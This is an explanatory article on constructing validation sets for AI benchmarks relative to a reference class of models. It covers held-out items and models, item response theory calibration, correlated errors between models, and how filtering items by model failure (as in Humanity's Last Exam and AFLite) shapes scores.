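# Constructing Validation Sets for AI Model Evaluations Relative to a Reference Class of Models

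## Items, models and what a validation set checks

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For language models, it is usually a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers use benchmark scores to compare versions of a model. The EU's AI Act also lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues note in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025).

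People who build an evaluation run existing models on draft questions to find out which questions are too easy, which have wrong answer keys and what a typical score is. These models are the evaluation's reference class. The finished evaluation is then used on a new model, which may be far more capable than any in the reference class or may have been trained on the questions. A validation set consists of questions, models or both that the builders leave out of construction so that they can check the evaluation on material that didn't influence it.

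### The response table

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare a benchmark to a psychological test, with models as the test takers and data points as the test items. The results of such a test fit in a table with one row per model and one column per item. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, write it as a matrix whose entry is 1 if the model answered the question correctly and 0 if it did not. A small invented example:

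| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

An item is one question or task and its scoring rule. The five items, plus the procedure for running and scoring them, make up the evaluation suite. A, B and C are the reference models. D is the system under test, meaning the model plus any tools and settings it runs with. If the builders had kept items 3 and 4 away from the developers and the training data of all four models, those two items would be a held-out set. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has started a programme on this principle that tests volunteers' models on blind data inside a sequestered environment.

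Row totals give the models' scores. Column totals give a rough idea of difficulty. Every model solved item 1, so it cannot distinguish between them, and only D solved item 5. The table can also expose bad items. Truong and colleagues show that if the total score reflects a single ability, success on any item should correlate positively with that total. For item 5 the correlation is exactly zero. With four rows this is very weak evidence of a flaw, but in a large table it would be a reason to reread the item and check its key. On nine real benchmarks, expert reviewers confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the questions that such statistics had flagged. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems in which about 5% of the questions are invalid, the correction moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom to second from the top.

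Real tables are much larger. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses one with 1,348 models and 5,761 items. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Its tables use a 1 for the response that earns credit on the benchmark, so the same format works for tests of behaviour. The table with 1,348 models draws on the Open LLM Leaderboard. According to Krumdick and colleagues, most models on that leaderboard are adaptations of a small set of base models, so the table has far fewer independent models than rows.

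### Training, validation and test data

Machine learning already has separate terms for training, validation and test data, and "validation" is the confusing one. Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, describes the usual split. An algorithm fits the model's parameters to training data. The analyst compares variants of the model on validation data and picks the best. Test data, which neither step used, then shows how well the chosen model does on new cases. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, validation data is for evaluating and tuning the trained system, while testing data is for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market.

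In machine learning, validation data is used in building the model. A validation set for an evaluation is more like test data, except that it tests the evaluation rather than a model.

Camacho warns that analysts often select variables using the whole data set and only then split it into one part for building the model and another for testing it. The test part has already influenced the selection, so the model looks better than it is. An evaluation team makes the same mistake when it chooses items using the answers of every available model and then sets three of those models aside as a check.

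*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes an older practice in which people split a data set, did as they liked with the training half and ranked models on the test half. Language models complicate this because they are trained on huge crawls of the internet, and evaluators usually neither know nor control what is in the training data.

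### Holding back columns and holding back rows

Suppose item 5 and its answer appeared on a web page in D's training data, and D would otherwise have failed the item. D should therefore score 2 out of 5, the same as C, but the table wrongly shows it tied with B. This is an example of contamination, in which information about an item's answer reaches the system being tested by a route other than the ability being measured. Holding item 5 back would have prevented it.

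A developer can also use items to build a model without training on them, for example by trying fifty versions of the model on the same items and releasing the best scorer. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the chosen version's test error then underestimates its true error, sometimes substantially, because that version is no longer independent of the test data.

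Now suppose nothing leaked and D solved item 5 fairly. The team finds the suite too easy and deletes every item that D got right, leaving items 3 and 4. D scores 0 out of 2, behind C with 1 out of 2, although D beat C on the full suite. Any model used as the filter would score zero on the remaining items, however capable it is. Selecting items by a model's results can also inflate its score, if a developer keeps mainly the items on which its own system does well.

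If the team filters with C instead, items 2, 4 and 5 remain. C now has the meaningless zero, and A, B and D each score 2 out of 3. The filter did not determine D's score in advance, so the score is informative about D. But if the example includes the leak again, one of D's two correct answers is false credit. Excluding D's answers from item selection does not correct for a leaked item, and keeping the items secret does not help if D's answers determined which items were kept.

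Some recent work holds back both models and items. Krumdick and colleagues randomly split their 65 models into 55 for fitting and 10 for testing, repeat this twenty times, and also hold back items and whole tasks. They then measure how well a few answers from an unseen model predict its accuracy on tasks for which they have seen none of its answers. After 16 answers, the mean absolute error over 112 such tasks was under 7%. *EvalResearchBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build their own feedback, shows developers four models, hides nine, and reports results for the two groups separately.

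Dividing the models at random probably makes the test too easy, because each of the 10 test models has contemporaries among the other 55, whereas a new release may have none in the table. For processes that change over time, Camacho recommends using test data from a later period, with a gap after the building data as long as the model will be used without an update. For evaluations, this would mean holding back the newest models for testing.

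### When a score says something about new items

D answered 60% of five items correctly. That is a fact about those five. NIST's *New Report*, published in 2026, calls it benchmark accuracy and separates it from generalized accuracy, the share D would get right across the wider universe of similar questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka make the same distinction with errors. For a model f and n items, each with a question xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, the empirical error is

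R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], is the average over the whole distribution from which the items came. For D the empirical error is 0.4. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are sufficient for treating it as an estimate of the expected error.

**The evaluation data must be independent of the model.** Training the model on the items breaks this condition, and so does choosing them based on its answers. Teams guard against leaks by searching for overlap with the training data, building a held-out set and controlling access to it. They also have to keep the model under test out of item selection.

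This condition can be relaxed somewhat. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives the size of the possible error for k models on n items. If people chose the models without looking at the items, the deviation is on the order of √(log k / n); if they adapted the models to earlier results, the bias can reach √(k/n). Ignoring constants, these are about 0.05 and 0.11 for 12 models on 1,000 items, and 0.07 and 0.32 for 100 models. The figures for adapted models are a worst case, and the paper cites replications in which popular benchmarks stayed useful after years of reuse, which it explains partly by the similarity between models. Similarity reduces the error from reuse, but it is a drawback in a reference class, where a team wants models that differ.

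**The items are independent draws from one distribution.** This assumption fails if somebody deletes all the items that C solved, because the suite is then no longer a random sample of what the builders set out to test. It also fails if ten questions are about the same passage, because their results are related. The remedy is to group related items and then draw the held-out items at random before any selection begins. Scoring with item response theory, which estimates the models' ability and the items' difficulty together, can also help. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) found that average scores on subsets of a benchmark depended heavily on which items were in the subset, and that item response theory predicted answers to unseen items better on every data set tested.

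**There are enough items.** For a score p on n independent items, the standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.6, that is 22 percentage points for five items, 3.5 for 200 and 1.5 for 1,000. To meet this condition, a team calculates how many items the held-out set needs before writing it, and reports the confidence interval with the score. The number needed depends on the claim. For example, NIST, which analysed 22 models on three benchmarks, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

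These checks cover new items for one model, so they don't guarantee that a difficulty estimate from three reference models will hold for a fourth. To test that, the team needs held-back models. As with held-back items, these should be unrelated to the ones used to build the evaluation and should resemble those it will be used on. The team also needs more than two or three of them, since so few provide little evidence.

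### Scores that move when other models move

A norm-referenced score, such as "D is joint second of four", gives a system's standing within a population. A criterion-referenced score, such as "D solves about 60% of problems of this kind", describes what the system can do regardless of which others take the test, provided that the kind of problem is defined. If a model E with five correct answers replaces C in the table, D drops to joint last even though its own answers are the same.

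The same thing happens less visibly in rescaled scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) converts a raw score s into z = (s − f)/(h − f), where f and h are the scores of a lower and an upper reference model. With C as the lower reference (0.4) and A as the upper (0.8), D's 0.6 becomes 0.5. If E replaces A, D falls to 0.33. Beam's developers replaced the upper reference with stronger models as their work went on, which suits a target that changes over time but makes early and late values of z hard to compare. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark, uses a reference that is designed to change. Its reference system comes from the two best-scoring models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and its designers expect the standard of safety to rise as such models improve. The AI Act also contains a norm-referenced definition. The European Commission page defines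 "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

Some evidence from image classification favours norm-referenced scores. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that model rankings carried over from one image data set to another surprisingly well, while accuracies did not. Rankings are less reliable on the multi-task benchmarks now common with language models, because adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

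In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call a population of models a very volatile reference point. They prefer scales with stated criteria, such as how many two-digit numbers someone can remember. Because scales for different abilities, such as memory and reasoning, have no common unit, they propose creating one by estimating what share of the world's people would succeed at each level. These estimates are also uncertain, because they rest partly on a language model's extrapolation from limited human samples.

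A plain percentage looks criterion-referenced, but it isn't always. Selecting the suite's items based on C's failures raised D's score from 60% to 67%, and filtering with a different model would have given a different figure. When builders use reference models to select a suite's items, every score on that suite depends partly on those models.

### A team with 1,000 items and 12 models

For example, a team might have 1,000 candidate items, each scored right or wrong, and access to 12 reference models. It must test a new model that no one on the team has run yet. Two of the reference models are earlier releases from the new model's developer. With one row per reference model, the full response table has 12,000 entries, and the new model will add a thirteenth row.

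Suppose that the team draws 200 items at random and sets them aside, together with three of the models, before it looks at any answers. The table then falls into four blocks:

| | 800 items for building | 200 items kept back |
|---|---|---|
| **9 models for building** | 7,200 answers, for selecting items and estimating difficulty | 1,800 answers, to check whether scores on the selected items predict scores on items nobody selected |
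| **3 models kept back** | 2,400 answers, to check whether the selected items work for models that had no part in the selection | 600 answers, the nearest thing to a rehearsal for the new model |

The 200 items are independent of the team's own choices, but they are not yet fully held out, because the new model may have trained on them if the team took them from a public website.

Three held-back models are also a very small sample. The team can run four rounds, holding back a different three of the twelve models in each and repeating the item selection from the start, so that each model is treated as new once. Even then, if the developer's two earlier releases share training data, a round that holds back one and uses the other for building will be easier than the real task.

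Choosing which models to hold out is harder if the new model turns out to be stronger than all twelve. A realistic test would hold out the strongest models, but the team also needs them to build the suite. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that removing the strongest reference models worsened predictions for target models much more than removing the weakest.

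## Choosing the reference class and measuring difficulty against it

The team with 1,000 draft items has 12 reference models, probably because those were the ones it could access. If 11 of them solve an item, the team can't tell from the pass rate alone whether the item is easy or the models it picked are strong.

### Why a pass rate depends on the class

Item response theory separates these two explanations. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, every model has an ability θ and every item has a difficulty b on the same scale. The probability that a model solves an item is

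P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A model's chance of solving an item depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

About 50% of models pass an item of difficulty 0 if every model in the class has ability 0, about 73% pass if every model has ability 1, and about 62% pass if the class is half of each. Items with the same pass rate can also differ in difficulty. If one team measures a 50% pass rate on the weaker class and another measures 50% on the stronger class, the second team's item is harder by a full unit. To convert a pass rate to a difficulty, a team needs the models' abilities, which are also unknown. Fitting software therefore searches for the abilities and difficulties that together make the observed response table most probable.

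Multiple-choice tests often use a longer formula with three parameters per item:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ and b are ability and difficulty as before. The discrimination a determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The lower asymptote c is the chance that a very weak model gets the item right, for example by guessing, so it is about 0.25 for a question with four options. With c = 0.25, a = 1 and b = 0, a model of ability 0 succeeds 62.5% of the time and a model of ability 1 about 80% of the time. If a is 2 instead, the model of ability 1 succeeds about 91% of the time.

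Estimating the extra parameters takes more data. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that guessing parameters are usually hard to estimate. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the three-parameter formula with one that leaves out c, and found a clear benefit on one of five benchmarks and mixed results on the rest. Even with 114 models, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) begins with a restricted fit in which c equals the chance rate and all items in a subset share one value of a. A team with 12 models should probably use the Rasch model.

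### Which models to include

The reference models should resemble the models that the suite will evaluate. *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this. It used the answers of 10 randomly chosen "source models" to pick up to 30 representative items from a benchmark, then ranked 77 other models on those items. On average over six language tasks, this gave better rankings than random items. But patterns found in one family of older models, the BERT family, carried over poorly to other families, and source models from all the families worked best. The paper offers this as a rule of thumb because it has no theory for choosing source models.

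The models also need a range of abilities. Under the Rasch model, the information one answer gives about an item's difficulty is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when ability and difficulty are equal, 0.10 when they are two logits apart and 0.02 at four logits. Answers from strong models therefore give little information about easy items, as do answers from weak models about hard ones. If all the models pass an item, their answers give only an upper bound on its difficulty, and if all of them fail it, only a lower bound. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, 8% of their total, because every generative model in the panel gave the same answer.

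A narrow class also distorts difficulty estimates for the items that remain. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) discusses using language models as stand-ins for human test takers, and reports that difficulty estimates become unreliable and bunch together when the simulated population has too little spread.

A large class can have this problem too. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted item parameters to about 6,500 entries from two public leaderboards. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 items had an estimated discrimination of zero, meaning that success on them did not rise with ability. They treat such results as describing the items and this population of models jointly. The same items might well have distinguished between models in a stronger population.

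For the team, this means including a few models that fail most of the items and as many strong models as it can get. If the new model is stronger than all of them, its score will depend on extrapolation.

### How many models

The information formula also gives a best case for precision, in which the team knows each model's ability exactly and every ability equals the item's difficulty. In that case, n independent models provide 0.25n units of information, so the standard error of the estimated difficulty is 1/√(0.25n), or 2/√n.

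| Independent models | Standard error of difficulty | 95% range for the pass rate at ability 0, if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 24% to 76% |
| 48 | 0.29 | 36% to 64% |
| 189 | 0.15 | 43% to 57% |
| 3,000 | 0.04 | 48% to 52% |

With 12 models, the team can tell very easy items from very hard ones but can hardly rank those in between. Quadrupling the number of models halves the error. Takayama and Shimizu found the same pattern in simulations with 100 items and up to 1,000 models. Asking one model the same question many times reduces the noise in its answer but, as they point out, doesn't add another independent model.

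Li and colleagues used answers from more than 3,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, at the large end of this range. They estimated item parameters from 90% of the models and gave the other 10% an adaptive test. The test starts with an item of medium difficulty, updates the ability estimate after every answer, and draws the next item at random from the five most informative at that ability. It stops when the standard error is small enough. On their version of HellaSwag, which has 5,600 items, abilities ranged from about −3 to 3. The adaptive test used about 41 items per model, and its ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by 0.157 on average. A random sample of 100 items had an average error of 0.240.

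Few teams can run thousands of models, especially on long or expensive tasks. Fei and colleagues used 189 models and 31,554 multiple-choice items, and they got more information from each answer by recording the probability that the model assigned to every option. If weak models tend to choose one wrong option and mid-ability models another, the wrong option a model chooses also indicates its ability. They estimate that taking this into account roughly doubles the information from an item.

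They then repeated the calibration with random subsets of the models and predicted whether other models would answer correctly. Five models were enough to estimate useful item parameters, and with about 40 models the predictions seem to have come close to those of the full panel.

Those encouraging numbers come from favourable conditions. Fei and colleagues drew the subsets at random, so their test was probably easier than measuring a new release. Their method also requires option probabilities, which they collected with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Some developers don't release these probabilities, and tasks in which a model writes a program or operates a computer have no fixed options. A team that records only right and wrong answers should expect precision closer to that in the table above.

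### How recent the models should be

Li and colleagues also tested how well a calibration works for models released after it. On ARC, a set of science questions, they calibrated the items on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average ability error was 0.126 under their strictest stopping rule, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. In a separate run they withheld all 321 models of one family, Mixtral, and the error was 0.091, so in this comparison newer models were harder to measure than an unfamiliar family.

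The loss was modest, with estimates of plain accuracy getting worse by about one percentage point. But all these models came from one leaderboard, and the later ones followed soon after the earlier ones. A calibration from 2024 might do much worse on a model from 2026 that reasons at length before answering.

The team should therefore include the newest models available and repeat the calibration when better ones appear. It should also keep some older models whose weights it can download, because the team can no longer run a model on new items if it is only available through the developer's service and the developer withdraws it.

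### Why related models count for less

Three versions of one model tend to make the same unusual mistakes, so they provide less information than three unrelated models. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the standard correction to Leslie Kish's work from 1965. For n models in families of m, with a correlation r between members of the same family, the effective number of models is

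n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If the team's 12 models form four families of three and r is 0.6, the effective number of models is 12 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 5.5, so the best-case standard error of an item's difficulty rises from 0.58 to 0.86. For families of unequal size, the average size gives a reasonable approximation. The formula also works for items. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to test prompts that share a template.

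When the team has money for four more models, the effective number can help it choose which to add. Adding one to each existing family would raise the effective number from 5.5 to only 5.7, whereas adding four that are unrelated to each other and to the existing models would raise it to about 8.4.

The calculation so far treats the families as independent of each other, but the evidence is against that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models even after controlling for company and architecture.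 This is a problem for the team because it most needs the strongest models and has the fewest of them.

In smaller panels, the effective number can be very low. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Treating the whole panel as one cluster gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective judges, and adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the number above 2.6. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates a correlation of about 0.52 among five models, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent models.

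However, these figures exaggerate the problem for a team that wants to measure difficulty, because two models often fail the same item when it is hard. For calibration, r should measure only the agreement that remains after accounting for ability and difficulty. Tieman and Markou (2026) come closer to this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and subtracted the agreement expected from each pair's error rates and from how strongly each question drew other models to the same wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the remaining agreement averaged between 0.09 and 0.17, depending on how similarly the two models wrote. These values aren't correlations and don't belong in the formula, but they suggest that the excess agreement is much smaller than the raw figures.

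The team can estimate r from its own table by fitting the Rasch model, subtracting the predicted probability from each answer's score, and correlating the residuals for every pair of models. With 800 items, the estimate for a pair with no true correlation would usually fall within 0.07 of zero. If r were 0.6 within families and 0.2 between them, the average over all 66 pairs would be 0.27, and the 12 models would provide about as much information as 3 independent models.

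Family names are a poor substitute for this calculation. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two. On rough numerical estimation tasks, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found high correlations between models but couldn't show that they were higher within families. Land and Bikel selected their panel by behaviour, avoiding any pair whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. This removes near-copies, but the highest remaining correlation was still 0.78.

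Even with a good estimate of r, if all current models share a misconception, the fitted difficulty of the affected items will be high. That difficulty applies only to models with the misconception, so it would be wrong for a new model without it.

### At what settings to run them

Each row of the response table describes a model at particular settings, and the same model's estimated ability can be higher or lower at other settings. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appeared on both of the leaderboards they used. One leaderboard recorded the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the other recorded whether the model's generated answer was right. Ability estimates tended to be higher on the second. When they treated each model's most probable option on the first leaderboard as its answer, the average accuracies on the two leaderboards became much closer. Individual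 models still differed from subject to subject, perhaps because the prompts also differed.

The safest choice is to run the reference models as the team plans to run the new one, with the same prompt, tools, time limit and number of attempts. If the new model can search the web and the reference models could not, the measured difficulty of a factual question no longer applies to it. Identical settings aren't always sensible, though. Land and Bikel followed the recommended defaults for temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and sampled ordinary models at 0.3 and reasoning models at 0.7 to 1.0. Either way, the team should publish the settings with the difficulties.

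One model run at three settings produces three rows of results but doesn't count as three independent models. *Anchor Points* used a panel of 87 model-prompt combinations, so the panel had fewer than 87 independent members.

### What fixes the zero of the scale

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted probabilities stay the same too. The data can't determine where zero is, so analysts have to choose. Land and Bikel set the average ability of their panel to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Fei and colleagues get a similar result by assuming in advance that abilities follow a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Analysts can also set the average item difficulty to 0.

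If the zero of the difficulty scale is the average ability of the class, it moves when the class changes. Suppose the team replaces its models with ones that are, on average, one unit more able. An unchanged item that had difficulty 0 now has difficulty −1, so it seems to have become easier.

To compare two calibrations, the team needs something common to both, such as shared items. Suppose 50 items appear in both a January and an October calibration. Their difficulties have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0 in January, and a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8 in October. The team multiplies the October values by 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 and adds 0.95, which restores the shared items' January mean and spread. A new item with an October difficulty of 0.4 then has a difficulty of 1.45 on the January scale. If the 50 items had leaked between January and October, they would look too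 easy in October, and the conversion would overstate both the difficulty of new items and the ability of new models.

Shared models can link scales in the same way, using their abilities instead of item difficulties. Li and colleagues divided their items into groups of at least 100 and calibrated each group separately. Every model had answered every item, so they used the models to put the groups on one scale. This method requires the shared models to perform the same way both times. The 22 models on Takayama and Shimizu's two leaderboards did not, so using them as the link would add the difference between the leaderboards to the scale.

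Scores on a published scale can shift slightly between editions. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1 has a score of 142.3 in one edition of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in a later one, probably because adding models or benchmarks to a joint fit can move the estimates for everything already in it. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the growth of the best score at about 15 points a year, so 0.4 points is about ten days of progress. Even so, anyone who compares two models should take both scores from the same edition.

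### Measuring difficulty without reference models

Measuring difficulty by human completion time is one way to avoid this dependence. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long skilled people need for each task and then models how an AI model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Human time replaces the Rasch difficulty parameter b, so a task's difficulty doesn't depend on which AI models have attempted it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, and testing a third model gives no reason to change either estimate.

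Human time is also easier to interpret than a position on an abstract scale. But it is expensive to measure, because somebody has to do the tasks or at least carefully estimate how long they take, and the cost grows with their length. Long tasks are now scarce. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks. The results also depend on statistical choices; a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

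A task's difficulty for humans can also differ from its difficulty for models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* cites a study by Brant and colleagues in which ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty of items in a Brazilian national test. A task that takes a person an hour because it involves a lot of typing may be trivial for a model.

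The other approach is to rate what each item demands. Raters use a written scale to judge, for example, how many steps of reasoning an item requires or how specialised the necessary knowledge is. A model's ability is then the level of demand at which it begins to fail. Romero and colleagues favour scales of this type, with stated criteria. Nobody has to solve an item to rate it, so the method also covers items that no current model can solve. Unlike a single difficulty value, the ratings can also suggest why a model fails.

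Ratings are only judgements of difficulty, so somebody has to check them against actual performance. They have some support in mathematics, where Hoyl (2026), also cited in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees*, found that features such as cognitive complexity and likely misconceptions predicted the measured difficulty of new items. Using a language model to rate items is much cheaper, but the model's errors can enter the scale, and replacing it with another model may change the results.

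With only 12 models, the team could rate the difficulty of all 1,000 items, time people on perhaps 50 of them, and compare the results with the difficulties from the Rasch model. If every model fails an item that raters consider simple and people finish in two minutes, the answer key may be wrong, or the models may share a weakness. Somebody should read the item before deciding whether to keep it.

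## Selecting items by how reference models answer them

The team's nine building models have answered its 800 building items, and the team must decide which items go into the suite. It can drop the items its models solve, keep those that about half the models solve, or keep those that strong models solve and weak models fail. It can also ask authors to write new items until a model gets them wrong.

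### What each rule keeps

Suppose three of the nine models are strong, three are average and three are weak, and that four of the items give these results:

| Item | Strong models correct | Average models correct | Weak models correct | Pass rate | Strong minus weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 0 |
| X | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 56% | +1 |
| Y | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 56% | −0.33 |
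| Z | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0 |

If the team drops every item that any model solves, only Z remains. This is a strict form of adversarial filtering, which removes items based on models' correct answers. It works well for a suite that has to leave room for models better than today's, but poorly for measuring how much of a subject a model has mastered, because the easier material is missing.

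Authors who write against a model produce more items like Z. They draft a question, run the model on it and revise the question until the model fails. This helps when the existing pool has few hard items left, but it can also select questions that the model failed by chance. If a model solves a question 80% of the time and the author tries five trivially different wordings, the chance that the model fails at least one of them is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

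Keeping only items with pass rates between, say, 30% and 70% would leave X and Y. Answers are most informative when an item's difficulty matches the model's ability, so this rule suits comparisons between models about as able as the reference models. The suite will become outdated quickly, because much stronger models will solve nearly all of it.

Keeping only items that separate strong models from weak ones leaves just X. This rule suits a short suite for ranking many models. The negative difference for Y suggests a wrong answer key. But with only three models in each group, one lucky guess changes the difference by 0.33, so the team would need many more models to use the rule safely. The rule also tends to preserve the existing ranking, because it removes items that test skills at which generally weak models happen to be good.

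A team that wants to know what share of a subject's questions a model can answer should draw a random sample of those questions rather than use any of these rules.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known suite that selects questions by model failure. It has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts. Before submitting a question, its author tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. Every model had to fail a short-answer question, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 logged attempts went on to human reviewers.

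On the finished suite, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Models that were not used to filter the questions also did badly. Grok 2 scored 3.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 6.6%, while o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images.

Phan and colleagues say that these low scores are partly by design. They attribute the filtering models' few successes to guessing and randomness in the models' answers, and they decided against filtering a second time. They also warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone could score up to 4.8% on average, because these questions make up 24% of the suite and have at least five options each.

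The filter left room for better models to score higher. About a year later, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) measured 40% for Gemini 3 Pro on the text-only questions. That score is the share of correct answers on questions that a handful of models from 2024 failed and that human reviewers then accepted, so it does not measure accuracy on expert-level questions in general.

### Eighteen filtering models on four data sets

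Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) seem to have run the first systematic test of how filtering changes an evaluation, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four data sets with each of 18 models in turn, and then evaluated all 18 on the remaining items. Two of the data sets, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

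In their method, AFLite, the researchers partly trained the filtering model on the task and used it to convert each item into a list of numbers. They then trained many simple classifiers on random subsets of the training data in this form, never on evaluation items, and removed any evaluation item that a large enough share of the classifiers got right. They repeated this until a round removed few training items.

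Stronger filters generally produced harder suites for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but after filtering with the strongest model none scored above 45%, where guessing would give 33%. On three of the data sets, though, the weakest models did slightly better under strong filters than under weak ones. Phang and colleagues suggest that these models rely on crude rules of thumb, and that a weak filter mostly keeps items on which those rules fail.

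The models' ranking changed with the filter. On MNLI and SNLI, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% under the strongest filters, with an average gap of 0.6 percentage points between adjacent models. Even with 1,000 items left, the standard error of each score would be about 1.5 points, so noise could explain much of the change in ranking. On the common-sense data sets, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

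When the filter and the evaluated model came from the same pretrained base, the evaluated model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Noise doesn't explain this effect. A suite filtered by one developer's model may therefore be unfairly hard for other models built on the same base.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in two data sets that people had written to fool a model. In the second and third rounds of one of them, ANLI, the writers targeted RoBERTa-Large, which later scored well below chance on those rounds while most other models scored close to chance. This evidence is more limited because only two of the 18 models had been targets.

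### A filter that failed against a stronger model

A team may also make a test more valid by removing questions that a model can answer for the wrong reason. Ovcharov (2026) tried this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Some of the correct answers can be recognised without reading the question. For example, one question asks what a child under 14 may do alone, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the wording of the civil code.

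Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 each item's options eight times, in random order and without the question. He removed an item if the model chose the right option at least five times, which would happen by guessing on 2.7% of items. On the 8,128 remaining items, with the question still hidden, Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

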